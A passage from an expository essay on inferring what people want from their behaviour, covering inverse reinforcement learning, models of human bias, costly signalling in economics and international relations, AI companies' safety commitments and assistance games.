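A program can produce the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a few extra symbols. The policy's shortest description is therefore at most slightly longer than that of the simplest compatible pair. But each of the three pairs in the table takes only a few more symbols than the policy, because the program only has to add an instruction like "ignore the reward". All three are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Reversing both signs also takes only a few symbols,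 so the true pair and its opposite have nearly the same complexity.

What counts as a few symbols depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. The paper excludes such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the basic operations are short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Two pairs can also be nearly equal in simplicity but far apart in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra binary digit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of only ten digits makes one pair about 1,000 times as probable as the other, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

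The argument so far shows that we can't rely on simplicity to pick out the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger conjecture, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the three degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their reasons for this are mostly informal.

One reason is that a realistic account of a person has to describe their biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to say how large this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because under them the principal is either never biased or always as wrong as possible.

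People disagree about what counts as a mistake, so behaviour alone doesn't seem to determine whether someone made one. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same conduct. When Slovic and Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes without finding one.

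These are good reasons to think that a realistic account of someone's wants and mistakes would be long. For the conjecture to hold, that account must also be longer than the shortest description of the person's behaviour, which is itself complicated. The shortest program that reproduces the behaviour might do so by modelling the person's wants and their imperfect way of pursuing them. In that case the true pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones. The reviewer who praised this part of the paper also called its assumption about complexity strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in the authors' response convincing. The formal result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

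Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

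This kind of ambiguity matters more for preferences than for physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The theory is implausible, but anyone who used it would still get the right predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a program will do very different things depending on which one it acts on. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. One observer might decide that the coffee is a mistake and that the person would be happier without it. Another might decide that avoiding heroin is the mistake, since the person would want more after trying it.

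### What people assume about one another

In practice, people constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as choosing reasonably well. The hope is that a few such assumptions would be enough and that data could supply the rest.

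In their example, a poker player has a full house. Only an opponent holding the other two tens could beat her, but her opponent has been betting very confidently. She calls, and two exactly opposite rewards could explain why. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that he is unlikely to have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have read his confidence as a sign of a winning hand.

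Seeing the program behind her decision could settle the question. If it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she is playing for money. If it estimates them from her opponent's manner and calls when they look bad, she is playing to lose. But this works only if we know what the parts of the program stand for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. In real life we would watch her play a hand in which she knew her opponent's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work, but point out that interpreting that hand would also require many normative assumptions.

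### Modelling particular mistakes

One way to build in such assumptions is to list the mistakes that people are known to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to be tempted by whatever is close. In their model, an outcome's value falls with its delay $d$:

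$$\text{value now} = \frac{\text{value on arrival}}{1+kd}$$

Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 4, and lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 6. Three steps from the doughnut shop and four from the café, the walker values the doughnut at 4/4 = 1 and the café at 6/5 = 1.2, and so sets off for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café, one step further on, is worth 3, so the walker goes in. A *naive* planner doesn't anticipate this switch, while a *sophisticated* one does and may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

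The program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error. In one test, a walker chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one, when they took the long way round. The program calculated a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A model that allowed only for random error inferred a preference for doughnuts, since the walker had chosen them more often.

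Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 27 thought the walker preferred the café. This nearly even split is weak evidence that people reason exactly as the model does, but it suggests that many of them weren't simply counting visits.

The other experiments show how much an observer's explanation depends on what they already know. After seeing the walker go to the café twice, 120 people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the next walk. Other groups saw similar walks without this history and weren't told what the walker knew. They more often suggested that the walker didn't know a nearer doughnut shop was open, or liked the second shop better.

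This approach needs a list that includes the mistake the person made. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights because they underestimated the work. An observer whose list contains only hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. A program trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

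### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but the theorem still applies under that assumption, so they tried two ways of adding to it. In the first, the observer knows the reward in some tasks, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer the reward in the others. In the second, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the planner is close to optimal.

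The school could use the first option. It may not know how much its patron likes books, but it can be fairly sure that the patron would rather not waste money. If the price of sending falls from 4 to 1, the probability of sending rises from 0.88 to 0.99 for a sensible patron who values arrival at 6, but falls from 0.88 to 0.27 for a patron with β = −1 who values arrival at 2. The school could therefore tell the two apart from a few decisions at the lower price. A patron with β = −1 who hates books and enjoys spending money would still match the sensible one at every price, so the school needs its assumption about money to rule this patron out.

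Shah and colleagues tested both options on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator moving around 14 × 14 grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation, and half of them also chose partly at random. A neural network served as the planner. The program inferred a reward and planned with it, and the researchers measured what share of the maximum true reward it collected.

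| What the program assumed or learned about the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that it was optimal | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann choice | 80% |
| Learned it from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without a starting point near rationality, the program learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what they would do. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's moves, while the other methods predicted at most 64 per cent. Checking an inferred reward by how well it predicts behaviour can therefore be badly misleading.

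A neural network plans only approximately, and when the researchers replaced it with an exact planner, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose from 87 to 98 per cent. They concluded that the accuracy lost to approximate planning outweighed what the program gained from learning about biases. This conclusion holds for the demonstrators who didn't choose at random. For some of those who did, the exact planner scored below 10 per cent, and its average over all 12 demonstrators was 72 per cent, lower than the average for either method of learning the planner. The researchers simulated all the demonstrators, using a handful of known biases.

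### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of human choice will be entirely right. The practical question is whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives an encouraging result and a discouraging one, which applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, the paper constructs a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts, but whose true reward is very far from the one the observer infers. Real people are unlikely to behave like this person, who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data and so might be likely to turn a wheel by 10.0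 degrees but not by 10.1.

The encouraging answer requires that behaviour respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must not make them switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward's parameters $\theta$ then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

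Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real choice probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the model's $\tilde\pi$, and is 0 when they agree. The constant $c$ measures how clearly the reward shows in behaviour. Halving the model's error halves the limit. In grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated biases and with data from real players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

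For the patron who values arrival at 6, assuming β = 1 when it is really 0.8 gives a divergence of about 0.01. If β is really −1, the divergence is 1.5, and the theorem guarantees little. An observer can't tell from the patron's behaviour which of these applies, because the divergence compares what the patron and the model would do *for the same reward*. To measure it, the observer would have to know the patron's reward in at least some cases.

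*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses a stricter test. A model of the principal passes if, whenever it explains the observed behaviour, the reward it infers ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. For a single choice like the patron's, a model with a wrong but positive β passes because the error only rescales the utilities, while a model with a negative β fails because it reverses their order.

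Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure how large the errors can be and conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large ones in the reward. This is compatible with the result of Hong and colleagues, whose guarantee applies only under their smoothness condition and weakens as $c$ approaches zero. So an observer needs some reason to think that the condition holds.

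*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a milder result for a demonstrator whose behaviour exactly fits a reward close to the true one. The loss grows with the square of the distance between the two rewards, so a small mismatch does little harm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the mismatch is larger, the calculation still gives a definite answer, but it may not be the agent's own reward.

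A good decision can look bad when the record is incomplete. A doctor, for example, may have acted on something visible at the bedside that never reached the patient's file. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation. The method assumes that the expert chose well given what they saw, which is reasonable for an experienced doctor but would be risky for a novice.

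### People who are still learning

A novice's early choices may reveal little about what they want, since the novice is still finding out what is good. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The service records the choices but not how much the user enjoyed each film.

The paper first considers a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss per choice, relative to always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The service can do nearly as well as this user by assuming that the genre of the user's last film is the best one. If the user's total loss after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, the service's is at most $1+f(T)$. With $f(T)=\sqrt{T}$, the service loses at most 0.11 per choice after 100 films and about 0.01 after 10,000. When the best action depends on the situation, the service can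 remember the user's last action in each situation, and its total loss is then at most $f(T)$ plus the number of situations.

But no method can guarantee learning how much this user likes each genre. For any prediction method, there is a no-regret learner for whom the error per step never shrinks towards zero. Someone who has settled on thrillers may like comedies almost as much or not at all, and will watch thrillers either way. The service can learn what to recommend, but it may be unable to tell what to offer when no thrillers are left.

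The service can learn more about a user who becomes Boltzmann-rational, because such a user still chooses the other genres sometimes. If the service knows β and the sum of the rewards, it can estimate each reward from how often the user has chosen that genre. The authors prove that the average error of these estimates shrinks as the user's own estimates improve. They conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for predicting the user's choice probabilities. Both models exclude the contrary patron because they assume that people get better at obtaining what they want.

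### When no demonstrator is any good

A group of imperfect demonstrators can reveal more than any one of them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the observer knows a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best. If one demonstrator always takes option A and loses at most 0.1 by doing so, A is worth at most 0.1 less than the best option. If another always takes B and loses at most 0.3, B is worth at most 0.3 less than the best option. The observer keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all these limits.

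Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can come close to those that make the best policy optimal, even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires the demonstrators to differ in such a way that every badly wrong reward would break at least one demonstrator's limit.

Kim and colleagues also prove that two common alternatives can fail where their own method succeeds. Maximum-entropy methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it is a common mistake. Ranking methods learn from which demonstrators did better overall. For each alternative, they construct cases in which their own method's error is as small as they like, while the alternative always infers a reward under which the truly best behaviour falls short of optimal by at least a fixed amount.

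The limits have to be correct, and the observer can't get them from the demonstrations. If they overstate a demonstrator's skill, the method may discard the true reward. Even with correct limits, a reward that is equal everywhere is never ruled out, as in the corridor, so the method needs an extra rule to avoid choosing it.

### A designer known only by its works

Philosophers of religion have long debated a similar inference, from the natural world to the aims of its maker. In section XI of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume considers someone who finds a half-finished building surrounded by bricks and tools and expects the builder to return. Someone who sees one footprint on a beach likewise infers that there was a second foot. Both inferences are sound, but only because we already know a great deal about people. Hume's speaker argues that we know God only through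 this one world and have no other gods to compare, so we may credit God only with what was needed to produce what we see.

Elliott Sober put the point in terms of likelihoods in *The Design Argument* (2004). The eye favours design over chance only if

$$P(\text{eye} \mid \text{design}) > P(\text{eye} \mid \text{chance}).$$

The left-hand side depends on what the designer wanted and was able to do. A designer who wanted animals to see might well make eyes, while one who wanted a lifeless universe would not. William Paley's inference from a watch to a watchmaker works because we know independently what human makers want. We have no such knowledge about a designer of nature, and we can't supply it by assuming that the designer wanted eyes because eyes exist. A defender of chance could just as easily assume whatever chance process would have produced them. Sober made the same objection to Stephen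 Jay Gould's argument that no sensible designer would have given the panda such a clumsy thumb. That argument also assumes that we know what the designer was trying to achieve.

Richard Swinburne's *The Existence of God* (1979) offers a way to meet this demand. Swinburne's specific hypothesis is that there is a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would know what was good and have no irrational desires to do otherwise, so it would act for the best. Swinburne argues that it is good for there to be creatures who can choose between right and wrong and affect one another, and that they need an orderly world to live in. God therefore has a reason to make a world like ours. The argument needs only a moderate probability that God would do so, as long as it is much higher than the probability of such a world without God.

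Swinburne derives the aims from his hypothesis and from moral reasoning rather than inferring them from the world. Critics can still ask whether we know enough about goodness to say what a perfect being would create, particularly given how much suffering the world contains. His reply also doesn't apply to a designer of unspecified character, whose aims remain as obscure as Hume and Sober said.

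## Costly signals from a principal that knows it is watched

The cartoon agent jumped barriers to reach the other side, and Alice walked around the vase to keep it intact. Neither was trying to convince an observer of anything. A principal that knows it is watched may choose an action because of what the observer will infer from it. This helps the observer if the two are cooperating, but a principal that benefits from being misread will try to act as if it had different preferences.

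Suppose the school puts its patron's name on any shelves it builds, and both kinds of patron value this at 5. If the school builds shelves after every crate, sending a crate is worth 6 − 4 + 5 = 7 to a keen patron and 2 − 4 + 5 = 3 to a lukewarm one. With β = 1, a keen patron sends a crate with probability 0.999 and a lukewarm one with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio falls from 7.4 to 1.05, so a crate now raises the probability that the patron is keen from 0.50 to 0.51, instead of to 0.88.

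If the probability that the patron is keen is only 0.51 after a crate arrives, the school shouldn't build. But if the school never builds, a lukewarm patron gains nothing by sending a crate to seem keen, so a crate is good evidence of keenness again and the school should build. The only stable outcome is for the school to build after about one crate in four. The keen patron then sends a crate with probability 0.96 and the lukewarm patron with probability 0.32, so a crate puts the probability that the patron is keen at 0.75, where the school is indifferent between building and not building.

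### When a cost separates the sincere from the insincere

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what could make an act informative when people have little reason to be truthful. His answer was that the act must be harder for the people it is supposed to exclude. If being believed is worth $b$ to everybody, an act separates the two kinds of sender when

$$c_{\text{sincere}} < b < c_{\text{insincere}}$$

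where $c$ is what the act costs each of them. For example, a firm might open its accounts to an outside auditor. An honest firm pays 3 in staff time, and a dishonest one pays 6 because it also has to forge the records. If being believed is worth 5, the honest firm gains 2 by inviting the auditor and the dishonest one loses 1.

| Cost to a sincere sender | Cost to an insincere sender | Value of being believed | Who would send | What the act tells the observer |
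|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Only the sincere | The sender is sincere |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | Both | Nothing |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | Neither | Nobody performs it |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | Both | Nothing |

The act in the second row costs the sincere sender as much as the act in the first, but it proves nothing. The last row shows that the observer also needs to know how much the sender wants to be believed.

These senders choose perfectly. If the senders in the first row are instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the sincere one sends the signal with probability 0.88 and the insincere one with probability 0.27. The likelihood ratio is then 3.3, so an observer who starts at even odds and sees the signal assigns probability 0.77 to the sender being sincere.

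Spence's example was education. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Studying doesn't make them more productive, but $y$ units of it cost the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones $y/2$. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't study if $2 - y^* < 1$, and the more productive ones will if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold whenever $y^*$ is between 1 and 2.

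Any threshold in that range sorts workers equally well, but a higher one costs more. If the two groups are equally large, everyone would earn 1.5 without signalling, and even the productive workers are left with less than that after paying for their education.

Because the threshold is arbitrary, an outside observer can misread the signal. Spence shows that men and women with identical abilities and costs could settle at different thresholds, say 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. An observer who knew only the men's threshold would overrate a woman with 1.5 units of education. If education costs productive and less productive workers the same, they may all keep studying even though it carries no information, because the employer assumes that anyone who hasn't studied is less productive. This can last as long as $y^*$ is less than the share of productive workers.

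### A patient deceiver

An insincere sender who gains 5 from being believed won't perform an act that costs 6, but one planning a single large betrayal might. For example, if the observer grants full trust after three such acts, and that trust is worth 20 to the sender, the acts cost 18 in total and leave a profit of 2.

An observer who treats the three acts as independent decisions, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.3, will assign probability 0.97 to the sender being sincere after the third. But if the sender chose all three as one plan, a sincere sender almost certainly carries it out, and a deceiver does so with probability 0.88. The likelihood ratio for the three acts together is then only 1.14, and the observer's probability should be 0.53. A long record of good conduct is weak evidence if the sender stands to gain more at the end than it gave up to build the record.

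One defence is to look for something the principal can't adjust. Spence, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, distinguishes *signals*, which people can alter, such as education, from *indices*, which they can't, such as age. Whether something works as an index depends partly on the observer's theories. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, gives the example of an official who believes that governments start wars to distract from trouble at home. That official will see unrest in a rival state as a sign of aggression that the rival is unlikely to fake, while a colleague who doesn't hold the theory will ignore the unrest.

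### Sinking costs and tying hands

States face a severe form of Spence's problem. A government gains by convincing a rival that it will fight for territory, whether or not it would. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make such a threat believable. They can *sink costs*, by spending money now on something like a troop mobilisation, or *tie their hands*, by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. The usual penalty is an *audience cost*, such as voters' anger at a leader who backs down.

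The first kind of signal is sinking costs, which a dispute over an island can illustrate. Getting the island without a fight is worth 5 to a state that cares about it and 2 to one that doesn't, and moving troops costs either state 3. If the move would persuade the rival to leave, the first state gains 2 by making it and the second loses 1. Since both face the same cost, they act differently only because they stand to gain different amounts. The state doesn't get the money back even if the threat works, and having spent it doesn't change what the state will do if the rival stays. The spending can therefore persuade the rival only by revealing how much the state cares.

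Tying hands works differently. Suppose that if the rival stays, fighting is worth 1 to the state that cares and −4 to the one that doesn't, and backing down is worth 0 to both. Both states now publicly promise to fight.

| Penalty for backing down | State that cares, if the rival stays | State that doesn't care, if the rival stays | When the second state gains by promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fights (1) | Backs down (−2) | If the rival stays less than half the time |
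| 10 | Fights (1) | Fights (−4) | If the rival stays less than a third of the time |

A state that cares about the island will keep its promise to fight, so it never faces the penalty for backing down. A state that doesn't care is gambling that its rival will give way, and a larger penalty makes that gamble less attractive. But the larger penalty also makes that state prefer fighting a war it doesn't want to backing down and facing its voters. Its rival would then be right to conclude that the state will fight, but may be wrong to conclude that it cares about the island. A tied-hands signal is therefore better evidence of what a principal will do than of what it wants.

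Researchers disagree about how much audience costs matter in practice. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) fitted a game-theoretic model to the record of international disputes. In the model, raising a country's audience costs made it stand firm more often in 78 per cent of country pairings and made its opponent concede more often in 75 per cent. It also gave countries more incentive to start conflicts. These estimates depend on the model being right. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them.

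### Instalments and refunds

A state incurs sunk costs immediately, whatever it does next, but incurs the costs of tied hands later, depending on what it does. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that this leaves two combinations without a name: immediate costs that depend on the state's later actions, and later costs that don't.

| | Paid whatever the state does | Depends on whether it follows through |
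|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs: building a base abroad | Reducible costs: evacuating civilians before a possible war |
| Paid later | Instalment costs: running the base for years | Tied hands: a public promise to fight |

A *reducible cost* is one the state incurs now but can offset by carrying out its threat. Bomb shelters are a waste of money if there is no war, but they reduce the harm if there is one. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the families of American personnel at Guantanamo had left the base that day. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also received a report that US hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, shortly before he wrote proposing a settlement. Both steps would reduce American losses in a war without making the United States more likely to win. Khrushchev had other alarming intelligence on the day of the hospital report,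 so we can't tell how much the report influenced him.

*Instalment costs* are harder for an observer to interpret because they lie in the future. Quek estimates that a NATO base with 20 nuclear warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain. A state that announces such a base may close it early, so it may need to tie its hands to make the instalments believable.

### Testing the four mechanisms

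In December 2017, Quek gave 1,707 American adults a short scenario in which Country X threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one of the four mechanisms, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
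|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A large sunk cost or a large penalty for backing down made the threat more believable. When the cost was paid in instalments, the difference between a cost of 10 and no cost was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). A cost of 2 helped only when X could recover it by fighting.

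For the other three mechanisms, a small cost scored slightly lower than no cost, though none of these dips is significant on its own. Fearon had suggested that such dips might occur because a half-hearted signal may show that the sender wasn't willing to pay for a full one. Participants could reason this way, as the children did about Squirrel's box, because they knew that X could have paid up to 10 and saw that it had chosen 2.

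The sunk-cost result is the most relevant to preference inference. With tied hands and reducible costs, sending the signal gives X a new reason to fight, so participants could expect a war without inferring anything about how much X wanted the territory. A sunk cost gives X no such reason. The rise from 3.42 to 4.27 suggests that people inferred resolve from the payment, though they might also have thought that X would fight to avoid wasting its money.

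This table is a poor basis for ranking the mechanisms. The threats in the first column all cost nothing, yet their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenarios must have affected the scores a good deal. Reducible costs show the steepest rise partly because they start from the lowest score. At a cost of 10, they score no higher than tied hands.

In earlier experiments, published by Quek in 2016, people played a signalling game for money. The game had only one separating equilibrium, in which resolved players pay a cost of 2 and unresolved ones don't. Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, paying more often when the game had assigned them high resolve. But receivers ignored this informative signal and were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. A costless threat deterred about half of them.

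### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Quek's participants knew exactly what each signal had cost, but governments have to notice a signal among thousands of other events and decide whether it counts as evidence. Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to see which evidence governments used. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and assessments of the Soviet Union by the Carter administration and the second-term Reagan administration.

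She compared three theories. The *behaviour thesis* is that observers rely on costly actions, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. The *capabilities thesis* is that they rely on changes in the adversary's armed forces. Her own *selective attention thesis* predicts that leaders give most weight to evidence that is vivid or fits their existing beliefs, above all their impressions from meeting the other side. It predicts that intelligence services concentrate on weapons and troops because they are organised to count them.

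To tell these theses apart, Yarhi-Milo checked whether assessments changed when each thesis predicted they would, and what reasons officials gave at the time. An arms treaty is a good test. Assessments should shift when the adversary signs the treaty if the behaviour thesis is right, and when it removes the weapons if the capabilities thesis is right.

US officials in the Carter years had plenty of costly Soviet behaviour to interpret. The Soviet Union signed the SALT II arms treaty in June 1979 and invaded Afghanistan that December, while steadily building up its forces. Yarhi-Milo concludes that Carter, his national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and his secretary of state Cyrus Vance read Soviet intentions mostly as the selective attention thesis predicts. The intelligence services' assessments fitted both that thesis and the capabilities thesis. Across all three cases, she finds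 strong support for the selective attention thesis and mixed support for the other two theses. In *Knowing the Adversary*, her 2014 book on the same subject, she concludes that leaders judged adversaries largely by their own prior beliefs, theories and personal impressions.

The study covers only three cases, and in all of them a Western democracy was judging a dictatorship. Yarhi-Milo also deliberately leaves aside whether the observers were right. A leader who trusts a personal impression over a troop withdrawal is departing from signalling theory, but the study doesn't show that the leader did worse as a result.

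### Can the same signal drive people apart?

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, studied how prior views affect the way people interpret a single signal. They ran two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals of reassurance had the most effect on the people who needed reassuring least, so opinions moved further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept welcome information and look for flaws in unwelcome information.

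A rationalist can reply that Bayes' rule alone produces much of this pattern. Suppose three people see the signal and agree that its likelihood ratio is 3.3.

| Observer | Probability of sincerity before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.77 | +0.27 |
| Dove | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 |

The gap between the hawk and the undecided person grows from 45 percentage points to 62, though neither has reasoned badly. But Bayes' rule predicts that the dove moves least. It can't explain why the most trusting people changed their minds the most unless they were fairly unsure to begin with.

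Observers may also disagree about the sender's incentives. If the hawk thinks that being believed is worth 9 to the adversary, sincere or not, then both kinds would make the costly gesture and the ratio drops to 1.05. The hawk might also think that a deceiver would gain more, say 10, because it plans to exploit the trust it wins, while a sincere adversary would gain only 5. The deceiver then makes the gesture with probability 0.98 and the sincere adversary with probability 0.88, so seeing it should make the hawk slightly more suspicious.

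Yarhi-Milo accepts that rational observers can start from different beliefs. She argues that the test is whether people with the same prior beliefs and the same uncertainty respond alike to the same signal. If they are Bayesian, they should, and evidence against a belief should at least reduce their confidence in it, but on her account some leaders won't change their beliefs at all. The test is hard to run on historical figures, because two officials who agree about an adversary's character may still disagree about what it would gain by lying. Different priors about the adversary also can't explain why leaders and intelligence services looked at different evidence. To explain that, a rationalist has to add that they disagreed about which evidence was informative, or that some of it was easier for them to collect.

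### Promises about AI

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) gave the first full account of how these ideas apply to artificial intelligence. Governments and companies that develop AI make safety promises that outsiders find hard to check. The paper sorts possible commitments by Quek's four mechanisms. A public pledge to test models ties the developer's hands, and building large testing facilities sinks costs. Tracking the use of AI chips in data centres year after year is an instalment cost. Research into more interpretable models is a reducible cost, since the developer can recover some of it later through better products.

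Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar, which Imbrie and colleagues interpret as a costly signal of restraint. The decision meets Spence's condition if delay hurts a company that cares only about market share more than it hurts one that also wants to avoid a race. An outsider would still need to know that Claude was ready for release, because a company with an unfinished product would have waited too.

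Their other company example is the long document on GPT-4's risks that OpenAI published with the model. They thought it was a less effective signal because the rushed atmosphere after ChatGPT's release overshadowed it. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's.

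*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments. On average, companies earned about half of the available points, and 11 scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that anyone would need to copy a model. Some may have had good security that they didn't disclose. But if outsiders can't check a promise, a company faces no penalty for breaking it, so a company that never meant to keep it could have signed just as easily.

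## How AI assistants infer wishes their users did not state

Unlike states and companies, which may gain by misleading the people who watch them, users of an AI assistant normally want it to understand them, but they still don't state everything they want. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot pays immediately from the customer's current account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees.

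An AI assistant's user can answer questions, unlike most of the principals discussed so far, who were absent or silent. The assistant therefore has to choose between inferring the missing details and asking for them.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this relationship as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over possible rewards, which the human also knows, and updates it by watching the human act.

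In an assistance game, the robot receives the human's reward, so if the human loves coffee, the robot gains only when the human gets some. A robot that copied the human's tastes would want coffee for itself. The rules don't require the robot to learn the human's preferences or the human to teach them, but both have a reason to, because a better-informed robot raises the reward they share.

In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The table shows the human's two sensible choices when θ is 0.49.

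| Human makes | Value of those items | Robot then makes | Value of those items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Without a robot, this human would make two staples. If a robot is watching, the human does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, because the robot then produces goods worth 4.1 more. By the same calculation, making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. So a person who wants the robot to understand them may deliberately do the task slightly badly, which violates the usual assumption in IRL that demonstrators just do the task well.

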